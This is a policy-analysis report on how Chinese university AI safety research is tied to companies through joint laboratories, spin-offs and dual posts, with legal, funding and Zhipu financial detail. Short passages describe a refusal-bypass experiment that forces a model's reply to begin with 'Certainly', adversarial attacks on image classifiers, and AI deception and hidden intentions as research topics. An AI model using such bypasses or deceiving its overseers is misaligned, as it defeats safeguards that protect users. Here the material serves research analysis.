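# Joint laboratories, spin-offs and shared posts between Chinese university AI safety groups and AI companies

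## How universities and AI companies are tied in China, and how to test the effect

AI safety research studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. In China, universities and state-backed institutes do much of this work, and several university groups have ties to companies that build or sell AI. Such ties are common in Chinese engineering and existed before the interest in AI safety. Tsinghua University's list of closed research units (2020) includes joint laboratories with companies for smart buildings and bioengineering that ran from 2000 to 2005. The question for AI safety is whether these ties draw researchers towards safeguards that companies can ship in products and away from the problem of controlling systems more capable than today's.

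Researchers who want neither company nor state money have few other sources of funding. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that independent AI safety work in China "has basically no money" and that the country's largest AI safety institutions are government bodies or have government backing. Companies supplied 77% of all Chinese charitable giving in 2023, compared with 7% in the United States. The Chinese figure covers all causes, so it gives only a rough idea of who might pay for safety research.

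### Joint laboratories, spin-offs and dual posts

A joint laboratory is a research unit that a university and a company set up by agreement, usually with the company's money, data or computing power. Tsinghua University in Beijing describes its version in *Joint Research Institutes*. The university provides most of the researchers and some existing equipment, while the company provides the research funds, new equipment and a few researchers. A committee of leaders from both sides distributes the money and selects the projects, so the company helps choose the topics from the start.

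The sums are large for a university group. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's School of Electronic Information and Electrical Engineering (2022) generally expects at least 3 million yuan a year for a joint laboratory at school level, 5 million for one at university level and 20 million for a research institute. Central South University (2019), in Changsha, also asks for 5 million, but will take less from a leading company or a major donor. Terms are short, normally three years at Shanghai Jiao Tong and three to five at Central South before any renewal. At Shanghai Jiao Tong, the agreement takes effect only when the first payment arrives, and a missed payment suspends it. A professor who has hired students on that budget therefore has a reason to keep the company interested. However, Shanghai Jiao Tong's rules also call for an academic committee to guide the direction of research, and Fudan University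 (2016) describes the purpose of its joint laboratories as connecting the scientific frontier with companies' major needs, which does not rule out work on distant problems.

At one Shanghai Jiao Tong joint laboratory, the university and the company share the results of projects the laboratory funds. Under the revised national law on transferring research results (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2015), partners in a joint research platform must sign an agreement that settles funding, ownership and the division of proceeds. If the contract for a transfer project doesn't cover ownership, the partners jointly own any new inventions, each may use them, and all must agree to a sale.

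A spin-off is a company that university researchers found on technology from their own laboratory. One example is Zhipu, a developer of large language models that grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory. Investors pay for the work at first, and customers pay for it later. The university first owns the technology and can sell or license it to the new company or exchange it for shares. The company owns what its employees then make in their jobs. Founders and investors choose the research topics, and they need the work to produce something the company can sell.

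In a dual post, one person holds a university position and a company role, such as founder, chief scientist or shareholder, and may receive pay from both. Ownership of results is hardest to settle in this arrangement. The law assigns a result to an employer, whether a university or a company, if the person produced it while carrying out that employer's tasks or mainly with its equipment and materials. If a professor works out a method under a university grant and then trains the model on the company's computers, both employers have a claim. The professor largely chooses the research topic, so a company interest can influence it even if no one gives an instruction.

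People also move from companies to universities. The *Measures for Part-Time Industry Teachers at Regular Undergraduate Institutions*, issued by the Ministry of Education (2025) and seven other bodies, let universities hire company specialists to teach and take part in practical innovation work while they keep their company jobs.

### Weaker ties

Student internships cost a company little and can influence the direction of an intern's thesis. A 2026 placement scheme from the Chongqing Municipal Education Commission (2025) covers cars, electronics and materials, not AI safety, but it shows the usual division of labour. The company states its technical need, chooses a mentor from its staff and provides lodging and workspace, while the university remains responsible for the student's education. Ownership of the results depends on the agreement, and the legal test, which considers who set the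 task and whose equipment was used, would often favour the company.

A company that sponsors research grants can set the topics before academics apply. The Ministry of Education's research development centre for universities (2024) set up one such fund with two software firms. It offers each project 50,000 to 250,000 yuan, plus the use of hardware and software. Applicants must choose from a list of topics and build on technology that the fund provides. A later round, which Zhongnan University of Economics and Law advertised to its staff for projects running from April 2026 to March 2027, offers the same amounts. Even the largest grant is a twelfth of the minimum yearly sum that Shanghai Jiao Tong's engineering school expects for a joint laboratory. A grant of this size therefore pays for a narrow piece of work and probably doesn't affect the rest of a group's research.

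Shared authorship, where a paper lists both university and company researchers, requires no payment and by itself transfers no patent or software. The authors choose the topic themselves. Shared authorship is better treated as a sign of some other tie, because the same pair of affiliations could come from an intern, a professor with a dual post or two friends who wrote one paper together.

### The law on transferring research results

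The law behind most of these arrangements was passed in 1996 to promote "the conversion of scientific and technological achievements" (translation by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University), which means turning research results into products and other practical uses. Before the law was revised in 2015, a university could hold a patent without the power to dispose of it or a right to the income. Science and Technology Daily (2015), a state newspaper, described an invention at a national optoelectronics laboratory in Wuhan that needed 17 approvals before it was sold at auction for 10 million yuan. Managers who sold inventions could also be blamed for losing state property, a risk they avoided by doing nothing.

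Since the revision, state universities decide for themselves whether to sell a result, license it or invest it in a company, and they keep all the income. They must set the price by auction, listing on a technology exchange or negotiation, and must publish a negotiated price internally. The State Council (2016) confirmed in its *Provisions on Implementing* the law that universities need no outside approval unless state secrets or national security are involved.

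The revision also set minimum rewards for people who made important contributions to a research result or its transfer. At a state university, they receive at least 50% of the net income from selling or licensing the result, or at least 50% of the shares the university obtains by investing it in a company. If the university puts the result into production, alone or with a partner, they receive at least 5% of the operating profit each year for three to five years. State universities cannot agree to less than these minimums, which apply to other organisations only where no rule or agreement exists.

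The State Council also requires that the main contributors receive at least half of the total reward. A licence that nets 10 million yuan thus yields at least 5 million for the contributors as a whole, including at least 2.5 million for the main ones. In a spin-off where the university's technology counts for 20% of the shares, at least 10% of the company goes to the researchers. Universities may give more. Shanghai Jiao Tong University in principle gives 60% of proceeds to the inventors and splits the rest between itself and their department. The head of a university may take such a reward in cash but in principle not in shares.

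The State Council's 2016 provisions allowed researchers to work part-time in a company on transferring results, or to take entrepreneurial leave to work on a start-up while keeping their university employment, provided their university consented and they had done their own duties. Guidance from the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (2019) set the terms. Leave to found a company lasts up to three years and can be extended once, by up to three more, if the company has not made a profit. The limit at any one institution is six years. Researchers who stay in post may take a part-time company job or found a company, keep their university pay and promotion rights, and accept company shares as a reward. The university should generally agree unless the outside work interferes with their job.

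Since November 2025, the Shanghai Municipal Human Resources and Social Security Bureau (2025) has required the university, the researcher and the company to sign an agreement on working time, ownership and income before a part-time post begins. The university must also disclose the post internally, and it continues to pay basic salary during entrepreneurial leave. Universities under central government may follow the Shanghai rule if their supervising department consents. The Beijing Municipal Education Commission's rules for city-run universities also call for a written application, approval and an internal notice. These notices stay inside the university, so dual posts are harder for outsiders to count.

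The framework looks settled for now. Nankai University (2025) still based its revised rules of January 2025 on the national documents of 2016, 2017 and 2019, and the Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026, as amended in April, lists no revision of the transfer law. In a policy review, a Tsinghua research centre on capital markets (2021) judged that the reward and entrepreneurship reforms had worked fairly well, but found that universities lacked clear rules for sharing the proceeds of projects that companies commission. This is a problem because much company-funded research takes that form.

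The law defines the results it covers as those "of practical value", and its rewards depend on somebody buying, licensing or using them. A chatbot filter easily meets these conditions, but a demonstration that some way of supervising very capable AI systems will fail may be very useful to AI safety researchers and still have no buyer. The law also requires government departments to consider the transfer of results when they assess universities and staff and allocate research money, so even groups with no company partner have a reason to produce usable results.

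### Four classes of work

A guardrail is a safeguard for a product in use now. A typical example is a guard model, a separate model that reads each request before the chatbot answers it. If the guard model labels a request as unsafe, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe, the product returns a refusal. Success is easy to measure from the share of harmful requests it catches and the share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake.

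Longer-horizon alignment is research on understanding and controlling systems more capable than today's. It covers deception, loss of control and the oversight of models stronger than their supervisors. In a common experiment, researchers have a weak model label answers, train a stronger model on those labels, and check whether the stronger model learns the intended task or copies the weak one's mistakes. The weak model stands in for a human supervising a system more capable than people. A developer couldn't ship the result as a feature but might need it later.

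Evaluation measures what a model does without changing it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a prominent case, in which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the organisation Concordia AI tested Chinese and foreign models for severe risks. Evaluations vary widely in purpose. A test of whether a chatbot refuses forbidden questions may serve mainly to get a service through the registration that many services need before launch, while a test for strategic deception is close in purpose to longer-horizon alignment. Counting both as one category will hide much of this difference.

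Capability work makes models better at tasks, with safety at most a side benefit. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, both state-backed institutes active in safety, also do capability work. Shanghai AI Laboratory releases the InternLM family of language models, as ChinaTalk points out, and the Beijing Academy trained the model Emu3.5. Classifying whole institutions as safety or capability groups would therefore mislead, so the classification has to be made for each paper or project.

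Some papers are still hard to classify. Suppose researchers suspect that ordinary refusal training changes only the first few words of a model's answer. They force a model to begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Certainly", find that it goes on to answer in full, and then train another model to break off partway through. The new model is safer to sell, so the work is a guardrail. But the experiment also tests a theory of why alignment fails, which matters for controlling larger models if the theory also holds for them. A reasonable rule is to classify a paper by its main comparison. The paper is guardrail work if that comparison measures whether fewer attacks on current models succeed, and longer-horizon alignment if it tests a more general claim about how training shapes a model's behaviour. If the two are evenly balanced, it is best to count the paper each way and see whether the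 overall result changes.

### Selection or influence

The claim that company ties favour guardrails could mean two things. Companies may choose groups that already build guardrails (selection), or the tie may change what a group does (influence). Either would cause guardrail papers to cluster in groups with company partners, but cutting the tie would change the research only in the case of influence.

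The rules on company posts give good reason to expect some selection. At Zhejiang University (2017), teachers may apply for a part-time company post or entrepreneurial leave when they have a result to transfer, and the Beijing rules refer to researchers taking their own or their team's results to a company. A researcher with a working filter therefore has a stronger application than one with a theory about future systems. The selection should be stronger for spin-offs, because their founders start from what their laboratory has already made.

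Separating the tie's effect from selection takes a comparison over time. A researcher can sort a group's papers by topic for some years before and after the tie, then do the same for a similar group without one. If guardrails rise from 40% to 70% of the papers in the group with a company partner, and from 40% to 60% in the other, the field as a whole was moving that way and only the remaining 10 percentage points could be the tie's effect. If companies had simply chosen groups that already worked mostly on guardrails, the partnered group would have started high, perhaps at 70%, and changed no more than the other group.

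A group's share of alignment papers can fall even if it does as much alignment work as before. If it writes ten alignment papers a year and then adds ten on guardrails with company money, the share falls from 100% to 50%. Companies crowd out longer-horizon research only if the number of such papers falls, or grows more slowly than it would have without the tie.

Central South University wants a record of cooperation before it approves a joint unit, so a company may have influenced the group's topics for years before the official start. Figures from before that date would then already include part of the effect. Tsinghua's list of closed units helps because it gives the years in which each one opened and closed. A group that returns to its old mix of topics after the funding stops is better evidence of influence than one that only changed its topics when the funding began, because a trend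 across the field would seldom reverse just when one contract ends.

Published papers may also omit some of what a group builds for a company, because partners in a transfer project must agree on how to keep technical secrets. Guardrails close to a product are the most likely to be missing. Project records would be more direct evidence, since they could show who proposed each topic, what the joint committee turned down, and whether a student's thesis changed after a placement. If a committee rejected a longer-term proposal in favour of a filter, for example, that would show influence that a count of published papers would miss.

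## What the joint laboratories were set up to do

Universities and companies seldom publish project records, but they usually announce a new laboratory. The announcement gives the partners, date and purpose, so it can show whether they planned any safety work at the start.

### ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok and runs the popular Chinese chatbot Doubao, opened a joint laboratory called the SIA Lab with Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Zhang Yaqin, a scientist and entrepreneur, had founded the institute in 2020 to bring AI into industry. According to ByteDance Seed's *ByteDance and Tsinghua AIR Establish Joint Research Center to Advance Industry-Academia-Research Collaboration* (2024), the laboratory would study large language models and aim to build more general systems that perform better in internet applications and on complex tasks. Zhang expected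 the university's researchers to explore basic technology while ByteDance supplied data, computing power, engineering and real uses to work on. The partners did not disclose how much money or computing power the laboratory would receive.

Each side also supplied a director. Tsinghua AIR's *AIR established the Joint Research Center for Scalable Large Model Intelligence Technology* (2024) names Zhou Hao, an associate professor at the institute, as director and Wang Mingxuan, a senior researcher at ByteDance, as joint director, so ByteDance probably has a say in the daily work as well as the budget.

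At the opening, Qiao Mu, the head of ByteDance's model team, said he hoped for "valuable and meaningful long-term research". His examples were all capability problems, namely better reasoning, learning and memory, and further gains from making models larger. The partners did not make AI safety part of the laboratory's stated purpose. It comes up only in ByteDance's standard description of its model team, as the last item in a list of research areas. The institute did take an interest in the subject, and its news page linked to an item on Western and Chinese scientists who called AI safety a "global public good" next to the notice about the laboratory.

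Five months after the opening, the laboratory released DAPO, a method for training language models to reason. *DAPO* (2025) lists the SIA Lab as an affiliation, and its two contact addresses belong to Zhou and Wang. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and each answer gets a reward of +1 if its final result is correct and −1 if it is wrong. An answer's score is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

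If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87. A correct answer then scores about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. DAPO therefore drops problems that the model always or never solves, and draws new ones until it has a full batch.

Three other changes affect the variety and length of answers. Methods of this kind normally stop one update from raising the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) by more than 20%, so a 1% probability can rise to at most 1.2%. DAPO raises the limit to 28%, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and keeps the answers varied. It also gives every token equal weight, so long answers count for more, and it phases in the penalty for answers that run too long.

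The researchers started from Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. They tested it on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The model scored 30% after training with a standard method and 50% with the full version of DAPO. Dropping the uninformative problems added 8 points, more than any other change. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had reached 47% from the same starting model with twice as many training steps.

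DAPO is capability work, because its main comparison is a mathematics score, but one of its design choices matters for safety. When developers train a model on human preferences, they usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The DAPO researchers dropped this penalty, arguing that a model has to change a lot anyway to learn long chains of reasoning. A developer who used the method on a model that already refuses dangerous requests would want to know whether it still refuses them after training. The experiments covered only mathematics, but the researchers released their code and data, so a safety group could run that test.

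Tsinghua AIR listed DAPO among its research and industry results for the first half of 2025, alongside a biomedical model and an assessment of how well DeepSeek's models suit telecom networks.

ByteDance's laboratory with Peking University, opened in December 2024, is even closer to the company's daily operations. It develops system software, the programs that spread the training and running of a model across thousands of chips. According to ByteDance Seed's *Peking University-ByteDance "Doubao Large Model System Software Joint Laboratory" established* (2024), the partners had already published a training system for more than 10,000 graphics chips, and ByteDance was already using some of their joint research to run Doubao. The agreement made an existing collaboration official, so ByteDance more likely chose researchers who already worked on this topic than steered them toward it. The laboratory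 plans to work on model architecture, training software and cheaper ways to run trained models. Safety again appears only in the description of ByteDance's team.

One ByteDance laboratory focuses on AI and the humanities rather than on building models. Zhejiang University's School of Philosophy and Doubao set it up in November 2025. Pandaily's *Zhejiang University and Doubao Launch "AI & Humanities Innovation Lab"* (2025) describes its aim as giving students creative skills that cross disciplines.

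### Alibaba and Ant

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models, has worked for many years with Zhejiang University in its home city of Hangzhou. On 31 May 2017 the two signed a broad agreement that covered AI and information security among other core technologies (China Daily, *Zhejiang University, Alibaba sign cooperation agreement*, 2017). Zhejiang University's *ZJU and Alibaba Join Forces to Promote Research & Development* (2017) adds healthcare, big data and the social sciences, and mentions a joint research centre that the partners had set up that year. In September they and the provincial government opened a separate research institution, Zhijiang Laboratory (Dou, *Alibaba, Zhejiang Government and Local University Open Scientific Research Lab*, 2017).

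In May 2018 the joint centre gained a Cyberspace Security Laboratory, which built on an earlier laboratory for the security of internet-connected devices. Its research plan covered system security, connected devices, cloud security, data protection and "artificial intelligence security", according to Zhejiang University's *Alibaba joins ZJU in establishing cyberspace security laboratory* (2018). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the partners could have meant either. The other topics suggest they meant protection against attackers, as do the backgrounds of the two leaders, the information security scholar Ren Kui and Alibaba's chief security expert, Du Yuejin. Du valued Alibaba's many internet services as a place to conduct and apply security research. The laboratory had a five-year plan, which would have ended in 2023 unless the partners extended it.

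Alibaba's later university laboratories had other purposes. The company and Zhejiang University launched a digital health institute in March 2021 to work on cancer and other major chronic diseases (Zhejiang University, 2021). The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported two more laboratories in September 2022 in *Alibaba sets up AI labs with two prestigious Chinese universities*. Alimama, Alibaba's advertising arm, opened one with Peking University to work on AI theory, methods and key technologies. Damo Academy, Alibaba's research institute, opened the other with the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei to work on cognitive intelligence, speech, language, machine vision and privacy-preserving computing. Privacy-preserving computing lets organisations analyse personal data without exposing it, but it does not address what an AI system itself might do.

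Some of Alibaba's safety work with a university took place outside these laboratories. In July 2021 the company announced an in-house AI governance laboratory with 120 researchers. Synced's *Alibaba Announces the Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Governance Laboratory* lists fairness, interpretability (explaining why a model gives a particular output) and adversarial learning among the laboratory's subjects. In June 2021, a month before the announcement, the laboratory and Tsinghua released the Adversarial Benchmark, a platform for testing attacks on AI models and defences against them.

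The benchmark was probably connected to a competition that a Tsinghua machine learning group ran with Alibaba's security group in the same year. Contestants attacked image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, by changing pixels so slightly that a person would barely notice. Such a change can make a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The contestants could see the inside of each classifier, which made the test harsher than an attack from outside. The organisers' summary, *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (2021), explains that they wanted stronger attacks because incomplete or incorrect tests had made it hard to tell which defences worked. If a defended classifier labels 60% of altered pictures correctly under a weak attack but only 40% under a strong one, a developer who ran only the weak attack would overrate the defence.

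The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes across two contests, according to Visionlist's *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (2021). The winning method came from one of 1,681 teams, as *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports. The organisers then set up a public benchmark where anyone could upload new attacks and defences.

Tsinghua's research on this problem began before Alibaba was involved. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, had already compared attacks and defences, with a co-author from another company, RealAI. The competition gave the Tsinghua group prize money and many more testers. The work concerned the reliability of existing classifiers, so it is an evaluation close to guardrails, but its lesson about weak tests also applies to more capable systems.

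Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, has its own joint laboratories with universities. In 2023 it opened one with Zhejiang University for machine vision, 3D reconstruction and image generation (TechNode, *Ant Group partners with Zhejiang University to promote intelligent vision technology*, 2023). In July 2025 its technology arm, Ant Digital Technologies, founded a laboratory for AI and Web3 (internet services built on blockchains) with the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU). PolyU (2025) put the funding at up to HK$100 million over three years. That is at most about 30 million yuan a year, well above the 20 million that Shanghai Jiao Tong's engineering school expects for a research institute, but it also has to cover incubating projects.

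PolyU listed "trustworthy AI agents" in a later notice as one of that laboratory's three main subjects. An agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own. The phrase could cover research on agents that deceive their users, but in a laboratory for blockchain services it could just as well mean secure payments and reliable records.

Ant has also paid for safety research through a grant from a fund it runs with the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Yang, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the fund in *M3-SafetyBench*, which presents a test of Chinese language models covering general use and education. The team includes researchers from Beijing Jiaotong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Three public programmes also supported the work.

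### Huawei

Huawei makes Kunpeng server processors and Ascend AI chips, which it offers as a domestic alternative to American hardware. In 2024 it set up Kunpeng and Ascend centres with leading Chinese universities for what it called "high-value scientific research". In a separate plan, Huawei promised 1 billion yuan a year for three years to develop software and train people for the two chip families. That budget also covers companies and independent developers, so it gives little indication of how much any university receives.

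People at the universities describe the purpose in similar terms. Lin Xinhua of Shanghai Jiao Tong University said in a July 2024 talk on its supercomputing platform that the university's new Huawei centre aimed to train people and spread the use of the chips. PolyU opened its own centre with Huawei in August 2025, where its researchers are to build on Kunpeng and Ascend technology (PolyU, 2025).

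Huawei's most recent laboratory is for teaching. Beijing Institute of Technology's *BIT and Huawei launch world's first AI practice lab* (2026) describes plans to bring AI into courses from chemistry to law. First-year students learn on Chinese chips and software, which reduces the university's reliance on foreign graphics chips and on PyTorch, the software framework used in much published AI research.

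Huawei mainly provides computing power. Huawei (2025) calls Zhiyuan-1, which Shanghai Jiao Tong built with Huawei chips, the largest AI computing platform at any Chinese university. It has a peak speed of 633 petaflops, or 633 million billion calculations a second, and 13 petabytes of storage, according to Pandaily's *Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei Unveil "Zhiyuan-1"*. The platform is meant to be powerful enough to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters on campus. Researchers apply for time through a single university portal. Peking University's computing centre has run a less prominent cluster built on Huawei's Kunpeng processors since November 2024, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu.

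Huawei gains when researchers use its chips for any purpose, so an experiment on supervising a stronger model would serve it as well as a chatbot filter would. Its centres may therefore steer research towards guardrails less than a laboratory tied to a chatbot would, and they could give alignment researchers access to hardware those researchers cannot afford. However, the researchers may have to spend time adapting other groups' published code, because much of it is written for PyTorch and American chips.

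### Baidu, Tencent and the larger alliances

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, formed an AI innovation alliance with Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University and the authority that manages Suzhou Industrial Park. The partners want to create AI chips, software frameworks, models and applications. These goals closely match Baidu's own range of products and do not include safety.

Under an earlier state programme, China's main planning agency approved 19 national research laboratories in February 2017, including one from Baidu and one from Tencent, the owner of WeChat. According to the South China Morning Post, Baidu's laboratory was for deep learning and Tencent's was for big data.

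Tencent has a looser connection to a laboratory with safety in its name. In September 2025, a collaborative laboratory for the safety and development of generative AI opened in the Greater Bay Area, which joins Hong Kong and Macao with nearby cities in Guangdong. Its founders were government bodies, companies, universities, research institutes and media organisations. Two state bodies lead it, Guangdong's internet regulator and the provincial branch of the national cybersecurity response centre. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *GBA lab for generative AI safety and development inaugurated* (2025) lists Tencent among the companies at the opening but does not mention any contribution from it.

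The Greater Bay Area laboratory mainly helps companies meet existing rules. Since 2023, Chinese regulations have required providers of generative AI to carry out safety assessments, and Guangdong had 92 registered services when the laboratory opened. Qi Jiayin, a professor at Guangzhou University and an expert at the laboratory, said that many companies struggle with these assessments. A shared service lowers their costs and frees money for developing technology. Zhou Peng, another of the laboratory's experts, cited unethical and unreliable answers as examples of the risks. The site has a joint research and testing centre, and the opening featured a poster for a security model from the company Sangfor, according to Hetao Zone (2025), the district that hosts the laboratory. All of this is guardrail work or related testing. Regulators lead the laboratory, so company influence alone cannot explain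 its focus on present-day products.

In December 2025, 17 universities and eight companies and research institutions founded an AI open alliance under the guidance of the Ministry of Education. Tsinghua University's *AI open alliance launched to pool resources for innovation and application* lists national research tasks, training, open-source software and "independent and controllable" infrastructure among its aims. In Chinese technology policy, "controllable" means that foreign suppliers cannot cut off the infrastructure, not that humans can keep a capable AI system under control. One of the alliance's five committees covers AI ethics and governance, a remit that could include safety research but does not require it.

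### How often safety appears

The table covers the joint laboratories, centres and alliances described above. It leaves out Alibaba's governance laboratory, which belongs to the company alone, and the 2017 institutions that were national or provincial projects.

| Partners | Opened | Stated purpose | Money or computing power disclosed | Safety in the stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Tsinghua AIR | Oct 2024 | Large language models | No amount | None |
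| ByteDance, Peking University | Dec 2024 | Software for training and running models | No amount | None |
| ByteDance (Doubao), Zhejiang University | Nov 2025 | AI and the humanities | No amount | None |
| Alibaba, Zhejiang University (research centre and agreement) | 2017 | Advanced technology, health, big data | No amount | Information security |
| Alibaba, Zhejiang University (security) | May 2018 | Security of networks, devices, data and AI | No amount | AI security |
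| Alibaba, Zhejiang University (health) | Mar 2021 | Digital health | No amount | None |
| Alibaba (Alimama), Peking University | Sep 2022 | AI theory and methods | No amount | None |
| Alibaba (Damo), University of Science and Technology of China | Sep 2022 | Cognitive intelligence, speech, language, vision | No amount | Privacy |
| Ant, Zhejiang University | 2023 | Computer vision | No amount | None |
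| Ant Digital, PolyU | Jul 2025 | AI and Web3 | Up to HK$100 million over three years | Trustworthy agents |
| Huawei, Shanghai Jiao Tong | 2024 | Training people, spreading use of its chips | 633 petaflops on a related platform | None |
| Huawei, PolyU | Aug 2025 | Research using its chips | No amount | None |
| Huawei, Beijing Institute of Technology | Mar 2026 | Teaching | No amount | None |
| Baidu, Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool | No date given | Chips, frameworks, models, applications | No amount | None |
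| Greater Bay Area laboratory (many members) | Sep 2025 | Shared standards and safety assessments | No amount | Content safety and compliance |
| AI open alliance (many members) | Dec 2025 | Research, training, infrastructure | No amount | Ethics and governance committee |

Fourteen of the 16 joint laboratories link a university to a single company. Of these, only the 2018 security laboratory includes AI security itself in its stated purpose. Three more use a related term (information security, privacy or trustworthy agents), and the other ten use no safety term. The remaining two laboratories, which are larger groups, both include safety or ethics in some form. None of the 16 stated purposes mentions deception, loss of control or the oversight of systems more capable than people.

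Five of the 16 date from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when few companies anywhere had such problems on their agenda, but the pattern is much the same in the later ones. At least one Chinese laboratory does study superalignment, without a company among its founders. Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile* describes a Beijing laboratory for AI safety and superalignment with more than 50 researchers. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads it, and Peking University and Beijing Normal University are co-founders.

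Companies say they set up these laboratories mostly to build better models, apply AI or win users for their chips, and rarely to work on guardrails. If the laboratories take researchers away from longer-horizon alignment, more of those researchers probably move to capability work than to guardrails.

### What an announcement cannot show

Only one of the 16 laboratories was announced with a funding figure, which was a maximum. A laboratory with 50 full-time researchers can be announced in much the same way as one with a professor and two students, so the number of laboratories doesn't measure effort. If the single security laboratory had a larger budget than several of the others combined, the count would understate the share of safety work.

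Announcements also omit voting rules. Under Tsinghua's general model, a committee with members from both sides selects the projects, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company's members can block a project on their own. At the SIA Lab, Zhou and Wang may decide everything jointly, or each may run a separate group. Who decides matters most for a proposal with no commercial use, such as a study of whether a reasoning model hides its intentions.

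Abandoned projects are even harder to find. The South China Morning Post reported in *Alibaba donates its quantum lab to local university* that in 2023 Damo Academy gave its quantum computing laboratory to Zhejiang University and moved resources into AI. The transfer made the news because it involved a whole laboratory with valuable equipment. If a joint committee quietly dropped one student's alignment project, nobody outside would hear of it.

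Some laboratories may have done little after the signing ceremony. The SIA Lab clearly exists, because DAPO gives its name and its directors' addresses. For the others, a researcher could look for papers that list the laboratory as an affiliation, staff with posts there, and signs of activity after the first agreement expired. The papers would also show any safety research the founders hadn't planned, since members can work on topics outside a laboratory's stated purpose.

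## Zhipu: from a Tsinghua laboratory to a listed company

Joint laboratories disclose almost nothing about money, but a listed company must publish audited accounts. Zhipu, the language model developer that grew out of a Tsinghua laboratory, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on 8 January 2026. Its accounts show what it earns, what it spends on research and which risks it reports to investors. In August 2026 it had to decide when to publish a model that was unusually good at hacking, which tested how far it would put safety ahead of its business.

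### Origins and ownership

Zhipu came out of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group, which studies how computers can extract and organise knowledge from text. Two of the group's professors, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, were among the company's founders in June 2019. *Smart Spectrum Announced, "The World's First Big Model Stock" Is Here!*, an article from the Chinese financial news service Zhitongcaijing, traces the company to research results from Tsinghua ("Smart Spectrum" is a literal translation of "Zhipu"). If Tsinghua took shares in Zhipu in return for its technology, the transfer law would have entitled the researchers to at least half of those shares.

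Tang is both a Tsinghua professor and a founder of the company, and he still seems close to its technical work. Zhipu's model card for a recent release, *GLM-5.3* (2026), gives the technical report on GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series, as the citation for researchers to use. Tang is last in that report's long list of authors, where the senior researcher usually appears. Li is third from the end, and Huang Minlie, another Tsinghua professor, is fifth from the end. The list doesn't show whether each person worked on university or company time.

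Li also sits on the board's audit committee, which reviewed the 2025 accounts. Audit committees deal with accounts and financial controls, so the seat gives her some oversight of the company but no obvious say over the safety of its models.

Outside investors owned most of Zhipu before it listed. A note on losses per share in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* separates out the shares of investors with redemption rights, who could require the company to buy back their shares under agreed conditions. On average, these shares made up about 59% of the company in 2025. The announcement uses the company's English name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology. The company's shares have traded as Z.AI since 17 July 2026, according to HKEX's *Change of Company English Name*.

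At the end of that year, the company valued its obligation to these investors at 10.1 billion yuan, almost 14 times its annual revenue. The obligation became ordinary equity on the day of the listing. Until then, Zhipu's managers had a strong reason to take the company public, and therefore to show the fast growth that buyers of new shares look for.

Zhipu raised HK$5.0 billion by issuing 43 million new shares at HK$116.20 each. The new shares made up just under 10% of the enlarged company, leaving the earlier owners with about 90%. These percentages do not show who controls the votes, because founders and investors can agree to vote together. The company announced a further sale to professional investors in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate*, which would reduce existing shareholders' percentages again.

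At the listing price, 1% of Zhipu was worth about HK$518 million, or 470 million yuan. That equals 23 years of the payments Shanghai Jiao Tong's engineering school would expect from a company for a research institute. Even a small holding could matter more to a professor than any research grant. People other than the listed founders may also hold shares, because Zhipu opened its share incentive scheme to employees and to consultants and others it considers vital to its development. The company does not name the recipients, but they could include university researchers.

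### Revenue and research spending

The table shows how quickly Zhipu has grown. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Zhitongcaijing's *Smart Spectrum Report* (2025), which summarises the prospectus, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from the annual results. The latest figures come from The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). The last column is research spending divided by revenue.

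| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Research spending (million yuan) | Research spending as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 84.4 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 724.3 | 3,180.4 | 4.4 |
| First half of 2026 | 953.9 | about 2,100 | 2.2 |

Research spending is still rising, but it has fallen as a multiple of revenue since 2024 because revenue grew faster. The company attributes the 2025 increase in spending to a larger research team, more share-based pay and higher fees for rented computing power. It lost 4.7 billion yuan that year, or about 6.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue. Around 1.5 billion of this was share-based pay and a change in the value of the investors' redeemable shares. In the first half of 2026 the loss was about 2.1 billion yuan, slightly less than a year earlier.

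In 2024 Zhipu's revenue was only a seventh of its research spending, even before subtracting the cost of serving customers. Investors funded nearly all of the research, and they were buying a share in a company that promised more capable models. In the first half of 2026 revenue was almost half of research spending. If this trend continues, customers will have more influence over what Zhipu develops, and they are more likely to ask for a reliable product than for research on supervising systems that do not exist yet.

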